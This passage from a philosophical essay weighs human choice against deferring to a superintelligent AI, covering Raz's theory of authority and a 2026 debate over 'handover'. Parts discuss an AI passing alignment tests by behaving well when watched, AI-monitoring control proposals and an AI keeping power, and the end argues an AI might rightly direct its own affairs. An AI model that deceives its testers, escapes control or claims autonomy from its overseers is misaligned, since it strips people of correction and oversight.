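He argues that this would threaten the foundations of modern liberal societies, which justify rights and elections by treating citizens as responsible agents. He thinks it would also undo part of the progress made when societies recognised women and enslaved people as agents.

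In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher still has to support the assumptions that AI will be friendly instead of destroying people, and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much. The experiments on delegation give some reason to doubt the second assumption, since people often keep decisions even when a better decision-maker is available. Also, what a society is built on is not necessarily good. Aristocracies, for example, were built on honour, but few people now regret that duelling went out of fashion. To show that losing agency would be bad, and not just a great change, Danaher has to establish that agency is valuable in itself or necessary for something else that is.

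### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what people would do if AI went well and human effort was no longer needed for anything, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of work a "shallow" redundancy, which a good culture of leisure could deal with. In "deep" redundancy, even leisure would lose its usual point. For example, tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and AI could edit your brain so that you knew anatomy without studying it.

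Bostrom is fairly optimistic. He thinks people could enjoy intense pleasure and beauty, and could have "artificial purpose" by taking up goals for the sake of pursuing them. Games already work this way. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but accepts rules that make it harder and then really cares about getting it in.

Some people want their efforts to make a real difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save from sadness. The reviewer rightly finds this gimmicky. If the sadness exists only to give the climber a purpose, the two could skip both the promise and the climb. Another suggestion is more convincing. Suppose your grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her. A robot can't do that for you, because she wanted *you* to remember her. Such goals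 survive deep redundancy because, as with the anniversary present, part of the goal is that a particular person does it.

Bostrom also doubts that a meaningful life has to produce anything. Hammerton contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks meaning requires orienting yourself towards the good in a way that creates value. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things that exist. His suggestion answers the charge that life would be meaningless, but it hardly answers Danaher's worry, because someone who only appreciates what others provide is still a recipient. Hammerton adds that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experiences against lost meaning, so readers can't tell whether people would be better off overall.

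Games do better, since players make plans and act on them. But most games involve little *moral* agency, because nobody is seriously harmed when a player loses. Bostrom briefly mentions places where the safety net has been removed, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. The reviewer asks what should happen if a dying climber changes their mind and begs for rescue, and whether the law should allow places where nobody would come to help. People would have to settle such questions, and somebody's life could depend on the answer, so a solved world would keep moral agency most fully where people had agreed to leave some dangers in place.

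### What the word "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to comparing people and machines by their performance. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solves problems faster. She thinks the label "superhuman" devalues human agency by hiding what people care about in being human.

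AI has become far more capable since she wrote, so her remarks about the limits of AI tools need updating, but her objection to the label doesn't depend on those limits. A machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task is superhuman at those tasks, but that has no bearing on what people are worth unless their worth lies in performing them. The spectator argument makes a similar jump from how well Ana chooses to what her choosing is worth.

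Still, Vallor's objection supports the value of people more than the value of their choices. Ana could be conscious and capable of joy, fear and love even if she never decided anything important. A defense of choosing has to explain what choosing adds to such a life, as Scanlon, Mill and Bradford try to do.

### The rat in the maze

Defenders of the necessity view can't avoid these questions by relying on N3, the premise that whatever is indispensable to certain knowledge keeps its value. A psychologist studying how rats find their way through a maze, for example, has to let the rat choose which way to turn at each fork, because steering it would make the experiment useless. The rat's choices are indispensable, and the psychologist has a good reason to protect them. But the rat has no say in which maze it enters or what happens to it afterwards.

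If a superintelligence left part of the economy free so that it could test its forecasts, it could value shoppers' choices as data without caring whether the shoppers were happy with what they bought.

Being indispensable also can't explain why people have rights that rats lack. An economist running a lottery experiment needs the participants' choices as much as the psychologist needs the rat's, but has to ask for the participants' consent and let them leave. People also keep their rights when their choices aren't needed. A shop learns nothing when a customer buys the same milk they have bought for ten years, but the customer still has the right to choose which milk to buy.

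At least three things have to be added to get from "indispensable" to "valuable" in the sense the necessity view needs:

- *The knowledge has to matter to the chooser.* The rat has no interest in a theory of how rats navigate, but Ana wants to know whether medicine suits her and will live with the answer.
- *The chooser has to be able to act on reasons.* Scanlon describes a capacity for self-government, in which what people do depends on their own reflection, their reflection responds to reasons, and later thinking builds on earlier conclusions. He uses it to explain whom we can blame, but it also marks a difference between Ana and the rat. Both can learn from a wrong turn, but only Ana can ask whether she should be in this maze at all.
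- *The value has to last.* Either the need for new knowledge keeps returning, for instance because Ana keeps changing, or choosing is worth something to her apart from what anyone learns from it.

If choosing has worth of its own, S3 is false, and Ana can defend her choice without the argument from knowledge. Her decision to become a doctor would express what matters to her even if the AI had known it for years, just as an anniversary present can mean a great deal to someone who has already guessed what it is. This gives her a reason to want the choice, but it doesn't yet give her the authority to choose against better advice. If the AI foresaw that medicine would make her miserable, a value of one or two points for choosing might not outweigh the harm.

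## Whether people should hand decisions to a better decision-maker

People often let someone else decide for them because that person will decide better. A patient takes the dose a doctor prescribes, and a walker lost in fog follows a guide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority around cases like these. He called it the *service conception* because he thought authorities exist to serve the people who follow them.

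### Raz's test of authority

Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by following their instructions than by working things out alone. In 2006 he spelled out a further condition, that deciding correctly must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for yourself.

A person's own reasons are the ones they have regardless of what the authority wants. Ana has reason to follow a doctor's instructions because she already has reason to get well. This kind of authority also varies by person and subject. In one of Raz's examples, a government that can tell most citizens which drugs are safe may have no such authority over an expert pharmacologist.

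Raz thinks an authority's instruction should replace your own weighing of the reasons. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle a quarrel but reweigh the arguments after the ruling, there was no point in asking. Arithmetic supports him. Suppose Ana faces 100 decisions with two options each. Alone, she would pick the better option 70 times, while the AI would pick it 95 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 decisions, and the AI will be right about 28 or 29 of those. Ana gets 95 right if she always follows the AI, but only 82 or 83 if she follows it in a random half of the disagreements.

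To do better than 95, Ana has to recognise some of the AI's mistakes. Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though the error may be small. A total that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody repeats the whole sum. Ana could therefore generally follow an authority but refuse a clearly wrong instruction, without redoing the authority's reasoning. A superintelligence would probably make few clear mistakes, and she could miss the great ones.

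### Applying the test to a superintelligence

If S1 is true, an aligned AI passes the first half of Raz's test on almost every subject. Alignment is essential because an AI built to fill engineering vacancies would act on its owner's reasons instead of Ana's, so it would have no authority over her career even if it were far cleverer than she is.

The second half protects choices that express who someone is, which Scanlon also wanted people to make for themselves. It protects Ana's choice of career much better than her choice of antibiotic dose. But Raz compares following an authority with deciding alone, and Ana could also listen to the AI and then decide. Suppose each mistake lowers her satisfaction by 2 points. Deciding alone, she is wrong 30 per cent of the time and loses 0.6 points on average. If the AI explains its reasons and she then decides, she is wrong 10 per cent of the time and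 loses 0.2. If she just obeys, she loses 0.1. Obeying is half a point better than deciding alone, but only a tenth of a point better than deciding with help. The case for obeying an AI is therefore weaker when it explains itself well. The gap would stay wide only where she couldn't follow the explanation, as with most of a 17-million-line proof.

The test is harder to apply to public decisions. Ana has one vote among millions, so she would lose very little influence over tax rates if an AI set them, but citizens together would lose all of theirs. Some philosophers think Raz's theory overlooks this. Scott Hershovitz argued in 2003 that a democratic law gets its legitimacy partly from the procedure that produced it, and not just from how well people act by obeying it. Stephen Darwall has objected that even in private life, better judgement doesn't give anyone the right to command. You might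 retire richer if you did everything a financial expert told you, but that doesn't entitle the expert to order you to save, or to blame you for disobeying.

Darwall's objection seems right about orders. But it doesn't show that ignoring the expert would be wise, or settle whether people should give a better decision-maker the authority it lacks.

### The case for handover

In late 2026, people in the AI industry debated *handover*, the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from people to AI. The best-known defence is *Against Against Handover*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He sketches several arrangements, and Teslo reads him as favouring the fifth, which Alexander calls "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he writes, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People could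 ask it to arrange things as it saw fit.

Handing decisions to a better decision-maker is easier to accept if you think of a state as a provider of services such as courts, roads and defence. Hardly anyone insists on running their own water company, and a city whose water company kept poisoning people would be right to hire a better one. This argument closely resembles the first half of Raz's test.

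*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports similar reasoning from people who compare government to driving. They say people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that driverless cars are safer. They also say that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone.

The comparison works well for driving because almost everyone agrees that success means fewer crashes, and few people express their deepest values through how they drive. Voters, however, disagree about how much growth to give up for equality, or how much risk to accept for freedom. No statistics could show that an AI had answered these questions better unless someone had first decided what to measure.

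Alexander's position depends on something like S1 and an aligned AI, but not on S3, so it doesn't require the whole spectator argument. He could agree that choosing is valuable in itself and expect a fully aligned AI to take this into account. Such an AI might run the economy but leave Ana's career entirely to her.

### Choices by permission

Under that arrangement, Ana could choose her career only because the AI allowed it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Someone who favors handing decisions to the AI can reply that a fully aligned AI has no moods and would never change its mind for bad reasons. But Pettit's objection is about who is in control, and nobody, including Ana, could hold the AI to account if they thought it had gone wrong.

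Teslo makes a related complaint. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. She also sees hardly any satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another. She thinks even the optimistic version is closer to a dystopia. These objections don't depend on the AI choosing badly, so she could accept S1 and would still reject S3.

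*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) rejects S3 more explicitly. Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI. He holds that people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even when this means giving up some security and economic growth, and that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs. He thinks voting alone would not guarantee this because, as in gradual disempowerment, rulers may stop needing people's cooperation. He proposes a balance of power in which no company, government or small group can dominate the rest. He also thinks that when an AI's action endangers bystanders' health or property, it should be possible to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.

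That last proposal is more concrete than most of the debate, but it does more to ensure that someone is responsible than to keep people in control, because an official could be held responsible for thousands of AI decisions a day without having understood any of them.

The most radical critic is Jack Despain Zhou. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that anyone could build the AI that Alexander imagines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

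1. Every person, group and artificial intelligence is a coalition of competing wills.
2. So nobody has a single will that an AI could carry out, and no mind is perfectly aligned even with itself.
3. No settlement lets all these wills win, so a permanent peace creates permanent losers.
4. The losers are right to reject their own disempowerment.

The first two steps resemble Carlsmith's doubts about idealised preferences, and they count against giving society's progress a single score, V(a), as the arithmetic behind S2 does. But they prove less than Zhou wants. Human governments also serve divided people imperfectly. If an imperfect AI left fewer people worse off than an imperfect parliament, the AI's imperfection wouldn't be a reason to prefer the parliament.

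The word "permanent" makes the third step stronger. Losing an election is bearable partly because there will be another, but a superintelligence with authority over everything might never face one. Zhou's argument works best against a handover that nobody can reverse. Much of it would not apply to an AI that governed for five years and then needed a fresh mandate, provided the AI would actually give up power if refused one.

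Zhou, who says he is no specialist, already hears Claude's style in conference slides, YouTube videos and the articles people send him. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 can often recognize his unpublished writing, because he has developed his own voice over the years. He fears that people will lose such voices without ever deciding to. His concern comes closest to the necessity argument, since a voice like his exists only because a particular person kept choosing. Most other critics of handover rely on legitimacy and consent, and would object even if N1, N2 and N3 were all false.

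### Tasks and government

Much of the dispute has centred on Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Mills reported on 25 November that some of the company's employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also listed Amodei's own remarks:

- In November 2024 he said AI systems might come to lead scientific research and give orders to human researchers.
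- In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He added that their judgement could derive from human values.
- In February 2026 he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.
- He has also said there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

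The last remark almost states Raz's second condition and contradicts S3. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) explains that Amodei opposes handing government over to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks. He thinks that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is clearly desirable in many cases. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit AI's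 ability to develop more powerful AI by itself. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human agency while doing nothing different in their products.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a 2023 Anthropic slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that it had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

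Most of the remarks fit the distinction between tasks and government. An AI that leads a laboratory or stops a car is doing a task, and Raz's test supports this kind of piecemeal authority. Amodei's example of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as one possibility rather than a plan. His colleagues' remarks are better evidence about the company than about him.

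The distinction between delegating tasks and handing over control may not hold for long. If AI systems design the drugs, write the software, forecast the effects of each law and draft the budget, elected politicians could still hold every office but have little left to decide, even though no single delegation handed over control.

Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that building machines to replace people is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, since nobody voted for this and nobody would. That is a fair challenge to every company racing to build such machines, including those whose leaders speak most warmly of human agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI says he wants people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not be "okay" with a handover, but both are developing the systems that would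 make a handover possible.

### Whether it is going to happen anyway

Some people expect a handover without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, in an October lecture, described this as the prevailing attitude in the industry. He said people agree about a handover because they share the intuition that it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The lab employee whom Teslo quotes fits this description. He told her that a handover wasn't his preferred outcome and that his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

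Nobody knows how common this attitude is. Ball, who adapted the lecture into *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), has called it extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of them support handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. These are informal impressions, and they concern different things, since someone can expect a handover without supporting it.

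Competition is the main reason to think a handover is inevitable. Suppose half of an industry lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other half keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years the AI-run firms have 72 per cent of the market, and after 50 years they have 91 per cent, even if no manager changes their mind about handover. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon writes, in a message that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations do better by betting on AI and end up giving more and more of themselves to it.

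Ball told his audience that he despised the silent consensus. He argued that anyone who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That mistake is good evidence that such people misjudge the speed of the change, but it doesn't show that a handover won't happen. Ball accepted that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, many of the foundations of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

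Laws could change the growth rates in the example, though. If a law required a person to approve certain decisions in every firm, no firm could get ahead by dropping human approval. The same would hold between countries only if they agreed on the rule and could check that the others followed it.

Every alternative to handing decisions to AI that Mowshowitz has seen seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He adds that most companies and their leaders know people don't want a handover, but have no better idea and speak vaguely about democracy instead.

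Mowshowitz considers one serious attempt, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who proposes using AI to monitor AI. As long as aligned systems stay ahead, they can keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world, and people can stay in charge of the aligned ones. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it requires a limit on how fast AI improves, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. The safety organisation Apollo Research has made the more modest request that companies report to governments how much of their AI development they have automated.

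Mowshowitz's challenge is a good one, but it doesn't show that handover is desirable or that a stable alternative is impossible. His own exception also faces competitive pressure, since any country that broke a ban might hope to gain a great deal. But a ban has a practical advantage, because it would only have to restrain the few organisations that can train the most powerful models, whereas a rule against deferring to an existing superintelligence would have to restrain every firm, ministry and army that used it.

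### Whether anyone could check

Under Alexander's preferred arrangement, people must first establish that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this. The question is hard to avoid under Raz's theory, because he thought people must be able to know who has legitimate authority over them. Following a better judge reliably improves your decisions only if you can tell who the better judge is.

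A test helps to the extent that misaligned AIs fail it. Suppose half of the AIs that people might build are aligned and all the aligned ones pass.

| Share of misaligned AIs that pass the test | Chance that an AI that passed is aligned |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% |

A superintelligence with hidden aims would have a strong reason to behave well during a test and might know that it was being tested. The first row would then apply, and a perfect score would not be evidence that its aims were good. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since an AI that could fool people once could presumably do it again. Researchers would need tests that a deceptive AI couldn't pass just by behaving well, such as examinations of its internal workings.

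Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles, that the confidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be, applies here too. If handing over to a misaligned AI would do 19 times as much harm as handing over to an aligned one would do good, the chance of alignment has to exceed 95 per cent. If people could take the decision back after losing only as much as they had hoped to gain, any chance above 50 per cent would be enough. This is a strong reason to begin with tasks that people can reclaim, such as driving, and to leave irreversible transfers until last. But it assumes that the AI would return control, and a misaligned superintelligence in control of an army might not.

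Alexander's condition that people determine alignment to their own satisfaction also gives them an indispensable role. Somebody has to judge whether the AI's aims are good for people, and if an AI made that judgement, somebody would have to decide whether to trust it. People could be satisfied and still be wrong, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could satisfy almost anyone. And if people's values keep changing, a judgement they made in 2030 would be weak evidence that the AI still served them in 2080. An AI that had merely passed in 2030 might stop asking whether it still served them, though a fully aligned one presumably wouldn't.

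### An AI that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus looks for a way between deciding alone and handing decisions over. People may find modern decisions so complicated that they lose control of their lives without help, but if they accept it, they may end up following whoever designed the options. Behavioural economists have long defended the "nudge", which changes how a choice looks without forbidding anything, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Koralus thinks nudging threatens people's autonomy once AI uses it everywhere and on everyone. He proposes that AI should instead support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did by asking questions.

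A nudging AI might put engineering at the top of Ana's list and show her photographs of smiling engineers. A Socratic AI would ask what she enjoyed on the ward last summer, whether she would still want to be a doctor if nobody admired doctors, and what would change her mind. The Socratic approach suits N1 and N2 well because Ana does the testing and judging, and the AI helps her do it better.

Questions can also steer a person's decision. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another, then leads him to the answer with more questions. That seems harmless, since the boy can see from the diagram that the answer is right. Ana can't check an answer about her career this way. If her answer depends on which career she thinks about first, an AI could determine it by asking about one career before the others.

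Koralus wants inquiry to be decentralised. If Ana can put the same problem to several independent AIs, her parents and a doctor, no single questioner decides what she thinks about. This helps less if the AIs all learned from the same data and tend to ask the same questions. Inquiry also takes time, so it suits decisions about careers and constitutions better than emergency braking, where Raz's test would still favour letting the machine decide.

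### Serving ants

All these arrangements assume that an AI far more intelligent than people could keep working for them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares this to humans constrained to serve ants.

Taken literally, the comparison is unsettling for both parties. People serving ants could give them sugar, keep their nests dry and drive off anteaters, but that would use almost none of what people can do. Ants have no opinions about astronomy or music, so people would either leave most of their abilities idle or start deciding for themselves what a flourishing colony needed, perhaps for reasons no ant could understand. They would watch the ants' choices closely for information, as a psychologist watches a rat in a maze, and some would surely ask why they should serve ants at all.

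According to Mills, Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador has a good deal of influence over its owner, who will walk it even in the rain, but it doesn't make major decisions such as which town they live in.

Unlike ants and Labradors, people can know that something serves them, tell it what they want and object to what it does. This difference matters more than the distance in intelligence. Ana can ask an AI why it recommends engineering, point out something it has left out, and refuse. A superintelligence might find her slow, but she could still understand some of its reasons and it could understand all of hers. Raz's test requires this much understanding on both sides, since an authority has to act on the reasons of the people it serves, and those people have to be able to recognise that it does.

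If a superintelligence had interests that mattered morally, binding it to human wishes forever could be unfair to it. Alexander's proposal, unlike most of the alternatives, would let the AI choose a direction for itself as well as for humanity. A fair settlement might let the AI direct its own affairs without directing everyone else's.
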